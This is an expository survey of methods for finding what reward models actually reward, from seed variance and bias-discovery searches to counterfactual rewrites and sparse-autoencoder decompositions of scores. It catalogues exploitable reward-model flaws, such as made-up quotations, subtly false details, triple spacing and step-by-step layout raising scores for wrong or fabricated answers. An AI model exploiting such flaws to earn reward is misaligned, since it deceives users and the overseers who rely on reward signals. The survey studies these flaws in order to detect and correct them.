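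In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), average scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark varied by about 0.011 across five random seeds. Scores on the Ties subset, which depends on subtle differences between responses, varied by 0.072. Repeating the training with one fixed seed reduced the variation on Ties to 0.008, so nearly all of it came from the seed rather than the hardware.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten reward models built on Gemma 2B, with the same training data and settings, gave widely different scores to a single correct answer about who created Superman. Raw scores can exaggerate the disagreement, because the training loss does not constrain the constant that each model adds to all its scores for a given prompt. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, calls centring the scores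 a crucial step that researchers often overlook.

Runs with different seeds can agree on every training pair and disagree on other pairs, as the invented dataset of four questions shows. The run that started at *a* = 0 points for correctness and *b* = 0 points per word gave "Paris." a 1.5 percent chance of beating the longer wrong answer. A run that starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 ends at *a* = 2.1 and *b* = 0.3, and gives "Paris." a 65 percent chance. Both runs have the same loss on all four training pairs.

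If every run started with both weights within 0.1 of zero, all of them would give "Paris." a chance of about 1 to 2 percent. The runs would agree closely and all be wrong, even though the data would constrain the answer no more than before. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a general version of this point for models trained repeatedly on one fixed dataset. Where the data do not determine the answer, disagreement between runs comes from the random starting weights, and its size depends on how widely the developer spreads them. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the preference data determined the score.

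Disagreement between seeds can still help to divide up the residual reward. Suppose researchers regress the scores of several seeds on the same ratings, after removing each prompt's average. The residual for seed k is then

e_k = u + v_k,

where u is common to all the seeds and v_k is specific to one. If the two parts are uncorrelated and v_k has the same variance for every seed, the correlation between two seeds' residuals equals the share of the residual variance that is common. A correlation of 0.8 would mean that 80 percent is common and 20 percent depends on the seed.

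The common part includes the effects of the base model and the preference data. It also includes any noise in the ratings, because every regression uses the same ratings. Averaging scores across many seeds shrinks the seed-specific part but not the common part. In an example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every reward model in a group gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

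The seed-specific part arises by chance, but it is fixed once the reward model is trained, so the same response gets the same score every time. If one seed happens to produce a stronger preference for lists, a policy trained against that reward model will be scored with that preference on every prompt.

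## Finding features nobody named and testing them

Before measuring the effects of length, formatting and agreement with the user, researchers already suspected that these features influence reward models. A regression on named ratings likewise covers only the qualities someone thought to rate. Newer methods generate candidate features automatically by comparing responses people chose with those they didn't, or high-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones. The candidates are only hypotheses, so researchers test them by editing responses and scoring the edited versions.

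### Features in the preference data

A reward model learns from human choices, so patterns in those choices are a guide to what it may have learned. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method, WIMHF, for finding such patterns without listing them in advance.

The first step is to use an embedding model to turn each response into a long list of numbers that summarises its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other summarises how the two responses in a pair differ. A reader can't interpret these numbers individually, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each difference using a set of 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. The network learns to rebuild the original difference from those few active features, so each feature tends to capture a difference that recurs across many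 pairs, such as the use of emoji. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of the quality it captures.

In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of how the two responses differ. To check the description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and records which response fits it better. The researchers keep the description only if these answers correlate significantly with the feature's values. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features had descriptions that passed this test.

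The third step estimates how each feature relates to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression fits α, β and γ. Including ℓ separates the feature's effect from that of length.

To see how much the features capture together, Movva and colleagues predicted annotators' choices from all 32 at once. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a random pair in which A won receives a higher prediction for A than a random pair in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The features achieved an average AUC of 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B achieved 0.766. The gains over chance are therefore

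0.672 − 0.5 = 0.172 and 0.766 − 0.5 = 0.266,

and 0.172 / 0.266 is about 65 percent. Movva and colleagues report 67 percent, probably because they calculated the ratio for each dataset before averaging. This is a share of a gain in AUC, so it is not comparable with the R² values from the regressions on ratings.

Most of the gap in AUC between the features and the reward model is already there with the full embeddings. The features keep 84 percent of the gain that the full embeddings achieve, which puts the embeddings' AUC at about 0.70. Reducing the embeddings to 32 features therefore lowers AUC by about 0.03, while the reward model's AUC is about 0.06 higher than the embeddings'. Factual accuracy probably explains part of that 0.06 difference. Movva and colleagues excluded maths, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode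 whether an answer is right.

Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF did not use these explanations. A language model judged that 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33 percent for four inactive features picked at random. The matching was therefore lenient, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many features correspond to reasons people had.

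### What different annotators reward

The same behaviour can raise a response's predicted win rate in one dataset and lower it in another. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 percentage points. On Chatbot Arena, refusing the user's request lowers it by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which this feature was strongest. One response usually refused a toxic request correctly while the other often supplied unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the latter. The datasets also differ on tone, with informal language or slang adding 7 points on Reddit and a neutral, formal tone adding 9 in PRISM.

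Developers often combine preference datasets, and a reward model trained on both HH-RLHF and Arena is trained on contradictory preferences about refusals. This is another case of hidden context, but here WIMHF identifies the behaviour the annotators disagree about.

The description of a large effect can also be misleading. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability have a predicted win rate 34 points lower. About three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of it, including in answers to people who asked about it.

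WIMHF explains human labels, but a reward model's scores can differ from the labels it was trained on. In the WebGPT data, for example, people only slightly favoured longer responses, whereas the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. To explain a reward model with the same features, researchers would have to replace the human choice in the regression with the difference between the model's scores for the two responses. They could also train a sparse autoencoder on the reward model's activations.

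Movva and colleagues tested, in one case, whether a preference their method had found in the labels affects a reward model's scores. They trained a reward model on Arena data, and it got 8.9 percent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 right, where guessing gives 25 percent. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Accuracy rose to 46.2 percent, with no measurable loss on the benchmark's other questions. The preference was therefore affecting the reward model, and relabeling a small fraction of the data was enough to change its scores.

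### Searching a reward model's scores

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search the scores directly. They define a bias as a feature that a reward model favours and a careful reader dislikes, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the role of the reader. For each candidate feature A, a language model makes counterfactual rewrites that add A to existing responses. Two numbers summarise the result:

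R(A) = the average of r(response with A) − r(response without A),

J(A) = the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the response with A, counting a tie as half.

The feature is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

They applied this to the Skywork Llama model used in the length and sycophancy tests. Because preferences can depend on the subject, they searched 20 topics separately, each with its own synthetic prompts. In an initial check, for example, the model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts. Each search worked as follows.

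1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share. The researchers reverse the scores first, so that this model is in effect looking for faults in the answers it takes to be the worst.
3. After merging near-duplicates into 64 candidates, the researchers calculate R and J for each one on a sample of prompts.
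4. They discard the candidates with the lowest R or the highest J. From the rest they keep 16, giving priority to candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
5. A language model proposes four variations of each survivor, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

After five rounds, the researchers tested the remaining candidates on new prompts with three language models as rewriters. They also removed duplicates and any features that seemed acceptable to people. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 met the definition, with significant results on each measure for at least two of the three rewriters.

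The strangest of the ten is a preference for three spaces between words instead of one, found among questions about politics. The search took four steps.

| Candidate feature | R | J |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

A chance typo in one sampled response led to the first candidate feature. Typos and doubled words both lowered the reward model's score, but a later variation, triple spacing, raised it. In the final test, triple spacing added between 1.0 and 1.3 points depending on the rewriter, and the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 2 percent of the time.

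The effect of triple spacing depends heavily on the topic. Wang and colleagues tested it on all 20 topics, and it clearly raised the score in 11, by as much as 2.4 points for conspiracy theories, and clearly lowered it in 7, by as much as 3.7 points for workplace emails. The average effect over the 20 topics is only 0.07 points, so a regression that pooled them would show almost no effect, even though spacing moves the score by more than a point in most topics.

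The second notable finding involves prompts about plausible events that never happened. Adding a brief, made-up quotation from an official or agency to the reply raised the score by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but the judge preferred the result at most 18 percent of the time. In one case, the original reply said it could not verify whether a video game update had enabled play between consoles and PCs. The rewrite added that the game's developer had stated "No crossplay changes."

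Wang and colleagues suspected that this was one case of a broader preference, so they broadened the description themselves to specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that gap corresponds to a 93 percent predicted probability that an annotator prefers the fabricated version, but the judge preferred it 16 percent of the time. The search had found a related feature, but the researchers still had to read the examples to see what it had in common with others.

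Some of the other confirmed biases are debatable, because what counts as a bias depends on one judge's preferences. The reward model scored replies about conspiracy theories 2.5 to 3.2 points higher when they suggested speaking to a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress, but the judge preferred these replies only about 21 percent of the time. Many people might consider the suggestion an improvement when the original reply is just "I can't help with that".

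### Training a model to explain scores

Both methods above require a new search for each dataset or topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to read a prompt and two scored responses and propose up to three reasons for the difference in scores. Each reason must describe one behaviour that a small edit could add or remove, such as answering the question before giving background.

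The training depends on a filter with two tests. In the ADD test, a language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, and the score should rise. In the REMOVE test, it takes the behaviour out of the higher-scoring response, and the score should fall. Before either edit, a model checks that the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and weaker or absent in the other. It also picks out the short phrases that show the behaviour, so the edits can stay close to them.

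He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. They then had it generate several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs and ran both tests on them. They labeled explanations that passed both tests as preferred and the rest as rejected, then trained the explainer on these comparisons with direct preference optimization, which does not use a separate reward model. The table shows how often explanations of new pairs passed both tests when the explainer was a version of Qwen3-4B.

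| Reward model | Attributes from a fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer before filter-based training | Explainer after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Training on the test results helped with every reward model, and repeating the RM-Mistral experiment with different seeds changed its figure by less than 2 points. But more than half of the trained explainer's explanations still failed at least one test. The tests also accept any change in the right direction, however small, so a quarter of the explanations would pass both if scores moved up or down at random after each edit.

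In one published example, an explanation that passed testing revealed a fault in the reward model. The prompt asks for v in the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. RM-Mistral gave 4.8 points to a worked solution that arrives at 24 and 2.4 points to a bare answer of 4. Both are wrong. One proposed reason for the gap was that the higher-scoring response explained its solution step by step. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.6. RM-Mistral evidently rewarded the step-by-step layout even when the solution was incorrect.

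To look for features that a policy might exploit, He and colleagues kept only reasons that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. They found six mechanisms in 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral. Padding is a familiar one, but others are narrower than the features found in earlier studies. These include restating details of the user's question, mentioning related topics the user did not ask about, and giving a precise range of uncertainty without any basis for it.

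He and colleagues then made training pairs in which only the rejected response had one of these mechanisms, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary pairs, and trained the reward models further. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, RM-Mistral improved from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Training on the same total amount of ordinary preference data brought it to 76.2 percent, so ordinary data alone could produce about 70 percent of the improvement. FsfairX improved from 70.2 to 77.8 percent with the mixed data and to 74.8 percent with ordinary data alone, so the discovered mechanisms accounted for a larger part of its gain.

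### Why a rewrite changes more than its target

Correlations in ordinary responses are not enough to show what a reward model responds to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sentiment. If the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. A reward model that penalized typos but ignored sentiment would appear to reward positive sentiment. Collecting more responses of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

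The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

ATE = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))],

where y(1) and y(0) are two versions of a response to prompt x that differ only in whether they have the attribute. A dataset contains one of the two at most, so a language model has to write the other. In practice it changes other things as well. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. They also had responses from HH-RLHF rewritten to reverse their sentiment and then rewritten again to restore it. If the rewriter had changed only sentiment, the final responses would have had the same distribution of ArmoRM scores as the originals, but the distribution had shifted.

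The published rewrites from the two search methods have similar side effects. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks why waves are always on land. The edit was supposed to add an invitation to specify the type of wave, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about water on the moon. The score rose by 2.5 points, and the deletion may explain part of the rise. In Wang and colleagues' examples, adding the suggestion to see a mental health professional lengthened a refusal from five words to 18, although the rewriter was instructed to keep the length about the same.

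Using several rewriters shows how much the side effects of rewriting can matter. For prompts about TikTok ideas, three rewriters received the same description of "long, multi-sentence bullets". One rewriter's version raised the Skywork model's score by 6.4 points, while the other two raised it by 0.3 and 1.0. For triple spacing, the three results were similar and the words in the published examples are unchanged, so there is little reason to doubt that the spacing itself caused the increase.

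Editing more carefully also helps. He and colleagues compared edits anchored to specific phrases with edits made from the description alone, and had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how well each kind changed only what was necessary. Anchoring raised the average for REMOVE edits from 8.0 to 9.3, and a second judge also rated the anchored edits higher. But these ratings can miss small changes that affect the reward model, such as a difference in the number of spaces.

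### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, is designed to cancel the side effects of rewriting. It rewrites each response to reverse the attribute, then rewrites the result to restore it. It compares the scores of these two rewrites and leaves out the original. Both rewrites have been through the rewriter, so if it always corrects typos, neither has any.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for positive sentiment and 1 point for having no typos. The dataset has two responses with typos, a negative one that scores 2.0 and a positive one that scores 2.5. The rewriter always corrects typos.

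| | Negative original | Positive original |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Score after reversing the sentiment | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Score after restoring the sentiment | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Estimate from one rewrite | 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 | 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5 |
| Estimate from two rewrites | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 |

Each estimate subtracts the negative version's score from the positive version's. With one rewrite, correcting the typos adds a point to the rewritten version's score, so the estimate is a point too low when the original is positive and a point too high when it is negative. These errors cancel only because the dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative responses, which makes the average the correct 0.5. If nine out of ten responses were negative, the average would be 1.3. With two rewrites, every estimate is 0.5, so the average is correct for any mix of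 responses.

Wang and colleagues rely on single rewrites. Most of the attributes they tested are rare in ordinary responses, so to save money they used the original response as the version without the attribute. As in a dataset where nearly every response lacks the attribute, any general improvement the rewriter makes is then counted as an effect of the attribute. The judge's unfavorable verdicts on the rewrites make a large general improvement unlikely for most of the ten biases, but the rewriter could still have made other changes that raise only the reward model's score.

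RewardExplainer's two tests protect against false explanations in a different way. Suppose a behaviour truly changes the score by b, and any edit changes it by a further d. Adding the behaviour changes the score by b + d, which must be positive, and removing it changes the score by −b + d, which must be negative. An explanation passes both tests only if b is larger than the absolute value of d. In the example with typos, b is 0.5 and d is 1, so removing positive sentiment would raise the score by 0.5 and the explanation would fail. If edits have the same side effects in both directions, the tests reject false explanations, but they also reject true ones whose effect is smaller than the side effects.

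RATE assumes that a rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction. Suppose a rewriter adds a list whenever it makes a response more helpful and removes the list whenever it makes one less helpful. The two rewrites then differ in whether they have a list as well as in helpfulness, and RATE's estimate for helpfulness includes the effect of the list. RATE also assumes that a side effect changes the score by the same amount whatever the value of the attribute. If being free of typos were worth 1.4 points in a positive response and 1 point in a negative one, RATE would return 0.9, the effect of sentiment in text without typos, while the effect in the original responses would still be 0.5.

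Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimate is correct on average and approaches the true effect as the dataset grows. In their experiments, spurious correlations in the data strongly affected both the simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate, while RATE recovered the correct effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewriting to compare people with reward models, so a general tendency of GPT-4o to tidy text is unlikely to explain the gap they found between the two on length.

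RATE also averages the effect separately for responses that originally had the attribute and responses that lacked it, because a single average can hide a difference between them. In one example from He and colleagues, the question is whether a MacBook has three or four legs. Adding a description of the laptop's physical structure to an answer that claimed four legs raised the score by 5.7 points, while removing the description from a correct answer lowered it by only 0.7. An explanation may therefore add far more to the score of a bad answer than to that of a good one.

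### What the search methods miss

An analysis can miss a preference if the sampled responses never differ in the relevant way. For example, if both responses in every pair are equally religious, the pairs can't show whether annotators prefer secular answers. The way developers generate responses therefore affects which preferences an analysis can find. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. But PRISM's responses came from many language models, and the features WIMHF found there mostly concern style, tone and whether the response engages with the topic. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model instructed to give answers with diverse values, and the features there concern the content of the advice.

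Wang and colleagues measured this limit by adding artificial preferences to a reward model, such as extra points for section headers, and checking whether the first stage of their search proposed them. The first stage did so most reliably when a substantial share of the sampled responses had the attribute and a substantial share did not. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only ten trials. Later rounds can find attributes that none of the sampled responses had, such as triple spacing, but that discovery began with a chance typo that might not have occurred in another run.

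WIMHF has difficulty finding rare features even when the data contain them. Its autoencoder has 32 features to rebuild the differences between responses, so it gains little from using one on a difference that occurs in one pair in a thousand. Using more features helps somewhat. On Community Alignment, 128 features gave 72 distinct ones with reliable descriptions, compared with 24 from the usual 32. The larger sets did not predict annotators' choices better on average, which is a reasonable argument for using the smaller set to summarise a dataset, but a weaker one for using it to find an unusual feature that could matter later.

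Other features have no short description. On average, 12 of WIMHF's 32 features failed the check on their descriptions, and Movva and colleagues left them out of the later analysis. Some may be noise, but others may be real differences that a phrase can't capture. For example, researchers can measure a particular language model's typical style by likelihood, but it would be hard to describe in words that a rewriter could follow. All three search methods end in a verbal description, so they favour features that people can name once they see them.

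The definition of a bias can also exclude features that raise the score without making the response better. Wang and colleagues found that ending a reply about Python code with "Hope this helps!" raised the Skywork model's score by about 0.9 points with all three rewriters. The judge had no preference, so the phrase did not count as a bias. The definition also excludes features that both the judge and the reward model prefer, which could include bold text.

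None of the three methods measures how much of the residual reward is explained by the features it finds. Researchers could measure this by adding those features to the regression on named ratings and recording how much R² rises on new responses. The triple-spacing result suggests that they would have to let each feature's effect vary by topic, because effects that cancel across topics would otherwise stay in the residual.

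## Splitting the score inside the network

Tests with rewritten text measure how a score responds to a change in wording. With access to a reward model's weights, researchers can also take the score itself apart, because the last step of a standard reward model is a weighted sum:

r = w·h + b.

Here h is the network's representation of the response at its last token, w is the list of weights, the dot denotes the weighted sum, and b is a constant. If h is written as a sum of parts, the score is therefore the sum of each part's contribution, plus b.

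Single entries of h rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a response. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the result as an approximate decomposition into "feature directions" (*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026)). For one response, it has the form

h = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e,

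where each d is a feature's fixed direction, each f is how active that feature is in this response (zero for most features), b₀ is a fixed list and e is the reconstruction error. Substituting this into the readout gives

r = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + (w·b₀ + b) + w·e.

The number w·d is the same for every response. Nadaf (2026) points out in *reward-lens* that researchers can calculate it for each feature without running the model again. The bracketed constant cancels whenever two responses are compared.

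### A three-feature example

Suppose h has only two entries, w is (2, 1), and b and b₀ are zero. A response with h = (0.8, 2.0) then scores 3.6. The invented dictionary below has three features.

| Feature | Direction d | w·d | Activity f | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Bulleted list | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hedging | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

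The features add up to (0.6, 1.8) and contribute 3.0 points. The error is (0.2, 0.2) and contributes 0.6. Measured by squared length, as is usual, the error is less than 2 percent of h, but it contributes 17 percent of the score. An error of (0.2, −0.4) would be larger but contribute nothing. A good reconstruction of h therefore doesn't guarantee that w·e is small.

The term w·e is the part of the score that the features do not explain, and it can decide a comparison. If a second response scores 3.2, with 3.1 from features and 0.1 from the error, it has the higher feature total but a lower score than the first response. This remainder differs from the residual reward. The list feature has a clear label, but its contribution would belong mostly to the residual reward if the named criteria did not cover formatting. Conversely, w·e could contain part of the reward for correctness.

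### Where the formula stops being exact

Most language models divide h by a measure of its size just before the readout. The formula is exact if the autoencoder works on the rescaled h. If it works on h before rescaling, removing one feature changes the divisor and therefore every other contribution. Some reward models have no single w. For ArmoRM, whose head weights depend on the prompt, Nadaf's library substitutes the average of the heads' directions. *SparseRM* (2025) feeds the features into a small multilayer network, so a feature has no fixed effect per unit of activity.

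The formula fails most clearly for autoencoders at earlier layers, because the remaining layers combine the features in nonlinear ways. To measure a feature's effect, researchers have to remove it, run the rest of the network and record the change in the score. The changes measured for each feature don't necessarily add up to the score.

A different problem with working at the last layer is that features there can account for the score exactly and still be uninformative. For example, a dictionary with a single feature pointing along w would leave w·e at zero, but the only accurate label for that feature would be "scores well". Early layers contain more concrete features, such as a detector for asterisks, but a long computation separates them from the score.

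### Removing features and rescoring

An early study of this kind, posted on an online forum in 2024, examined a 7-billion-parameter preference model (an older name for a reward model) trained on HH-RLHF. The author used autoencoders at six layers, with about 32,000 features each, and looked at the 2,000 response pairs with the largest score gaps. The author used a gradient-based approximation to narrow each layer's features to 300, then removed these one at a time. The author labeled features by reading the responses whose scores changed most, and tested the labels on newly written prompts.

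Many of the features were superficial. One was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised a response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the score for pieces of web addresses or raised it when the response told the user "You're right". Removing these features usually closed only part of the score gap between test responses, so other parts of the network also contributed. Features that were active on film titles and famous names did not behave as their labels suggested.

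In SteerRM, Sun and colleagues removed features to reduce the effect of formatting on six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. They used public autoencoders trained on the original Llama model, with 131,072 features per layer, and only worked on the first ten layers because reconstruction became much worse after that. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. The researchers ranked features by how much more active they were on the Markdown version and how consistent the difference was. They then set the top ten features across all ten layers to zero and passed the reconstructed activations on to the rest of the network. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models on RM-Bench.

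| | Correct response has richer style | Same style | Incorrect response has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| After | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

Sun and colleagues argue that format preferences are often concentrated in a small subset of features. Removing ten features out of 1.3 million has a noticeable effect, and in all six models most of the hundred best candidates were in the earliest layers. But the removal shrank the gap between the first and last columns only from 41.9 to 29.5 points, about 30 percent. Some of the remaining gap may reflect length rather than Markdown. In a test that removed 5 to 50 features from the Skywork model, the three accuracies kept converging as the number rose, so the preference extends beyond ten features.

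The ranking also measures how features respond to Markdown, not how they affect the score. Any language model has to detect asterisks early on, so the result shows where the network detects formatting rather than where it comes to reward it. A transfer test supports this reading, since the Skywork model and Tulu-3 share the detectors but evidently use them differently. Removing the Skywork model's ten features from Tulu-3 raised accuracy from 33.9 to 62.3 percent when the incorrect response had the richer style, but lowered it from 91.9 to 54.2 percent when the correct one did. Accuracy on pairs with the same style also fell by 10 points.

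### Building the score from features

Zhang and colleagues avoid the long path from feature to score by keeping only the first half of a Llama-3 model. Their reward model, SARM, converts the last token's activations into features and computes the score as a weighted sum of those features. It has no reconstruction step, so the score has no error term.

The autoencoder learned from about a billion tokens of web text, using only the last token of each sentence so that its features would capture more than single words. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, at most 192 of them active at once. The researchers then froze the autoencoder and used Skywork preference pairs to train the layers below it and the weight given to each feature. GPT-4o labelled each feature from RM-Bench passages that activated it, and rated from 1 to 5 how consistent those passages were.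 The weight is positive for a feature labelled as calculations and programming and negative for one labelled as harmful actions and advice.

To test whether they could control the score, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose, and other scores barely changed. The rise follows from the formula, since multiplying a weight w by c adds (c − 1)w times the feature's activity to the score. The experiment therefore shows that this feature is active mainly on safe responses, which is a useful check on its label.

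SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, and a conventional Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters scored 71.8, so readable features need not make a reward model less accurate. The lead is uncertain because about 70 percent of it comes from the Ties subset, where scores varied most between random seeds in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. SARM's accuracy is also weak evidence that its feature labels are correct. A version with a randomly initialised encoder still scored 68.4, so preference training can build a fairly good score from features that had no meaning at the start.

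### From features to training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to find the training pairs that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and placed an autoencoder with 16,384 features three quarters of the way through each network. For each feature they calculated

s = (A − B) / (A + B + C),

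where A and B are its total activity on chosen and rejected responses, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the top rating. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80 percent of the time and never differed by more than two points.

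The researchers used the 32 features to score how strongly each pair favoured safe behaviour. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two parts of RewardBench after they swapped 5 percent of the labels. It also includes results for other ways of choosing which pairs to swap.

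| How the pairs were chosen | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By the reward model's score gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the text | 91.9% | 76.8% |
| By the 32 features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Only the feature-based choice damaged safety without also damaging chat. Removing the 4 percent of pairs with the lowest values of the same score raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 percent in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 percent in the larger one.

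These results show that the features identify influential training pairs, but not how much the features affect a given score, because s compares activity and does not use w. The direct evidence of that effect is a small test in which Shi and colleagues multiplied one safety feature's activity by five. This raised the scores of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs.

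### What reward-lens measures

Nadaf released reward-lens in April 2026 as an open-source library for this kind of analysis. Its main tools are:

- a "reward lens", which applies w to the activations after every layer to show where the score gap between two responses forms;
- attribution, which splits the score among the network's components, two per layer;
- patching, which copies one component's activations from the rejected response into the run on the chosen one and records how the score changes;
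- an autoencoder trainer that calculates w·d for each feature;
- concept directions, which represent qualities such as hedging as single directions in the activations;
- paired tests for biases such as length and sycophancy.

Nadaf applied most of these tools to a Skywork model and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs from RewardBench. In the Skywork model, half of the final score gap had formed by about 90 percent of the way through the network. In ArmoRM this point came earlier, at 64 to 78 percent on average, and varied more from pair to pair. The bias tests used only one to three pairs each, too few to say anything reliable about either model.

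The main finding is that attribution did not predict the effect of patching. Across 64 components, the rank correlation between the two averaged −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, based on only three pairs per model. On one helpfulness pair, a component in the last layer contributed the most (5.6 points), but patching a component in the first layer had the largest effect (30.3 points). Nadaf suggests that parallel routes through the network compensate when a late component changes.

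The patching procedure may also explain part of the mismatch. Only the rescaling and the readout follow the last component, so no later component can compensate for a change in its output. Replacing that output at the last token should therefore change the score by roughly the difference in the component's contributions. But the library copies activations position by position, and only up to the length of the shorter response. If the chosen response is longer, its last token keeps its own activations, and patching the last component doesn't change the score.

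Neither explanation undermines the formula for features of the last hidden state, where subtracting a feature changes the score by exactly its contribution, apart from rescaling. Nadaf has not yet split scores into these features but lists this as the next experiment. It would show whether a few features account for most of the variance in scores on new responses. The library's "distortion index", meant to estimate which qualities a policy will exploit, also has not been tested by training a policy against the reward model. Nadaf also proposes studying larger models and editing w to suppress an unwanted concept.

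### Labels and confounds

People or language models label a feature after reading the passages that activate it most, and a plausible label can be wrong. In SARM, the same sentence about code reusability appears as an example of the "calculations and programming" feature and of another labelled "general advice". SAFER's top-ranked feature is more active on chosen responses, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that promotes harm or discrimination. The label has the right topic but probably reverses the attitude towards it. GPT-4o and people could agree on a wrong label, since both read the same passages.

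Researchers can test a feature's label on text that wasn't used to write it. If a feature is labeled as responding to hedging, adding a hedge to a new response should activate it, and the score should change as w·d predicts. Researchers can also measure a feature's effect on the score even when its label is wrong or missing.

A feature can also separate good responses from bad ones by tracking something that merely accompanies quality. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues documented a case in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026). They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning texts from reinforcement learning and trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations as the model read them. A selected group of features separated the two classes with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. All 16,384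 features together scored 0.005.

Most of this separation reflected whether the solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99 percent of the high-reward texts and 69 percent of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only word patterns reached an AUC of about 0.84 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer alone gave an AUC of 0.70, with a wide margin of error. A general-purpose autoencoder not trained on these texts showed no separation. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their 0.79 mostly reflects fitting to this dataset.

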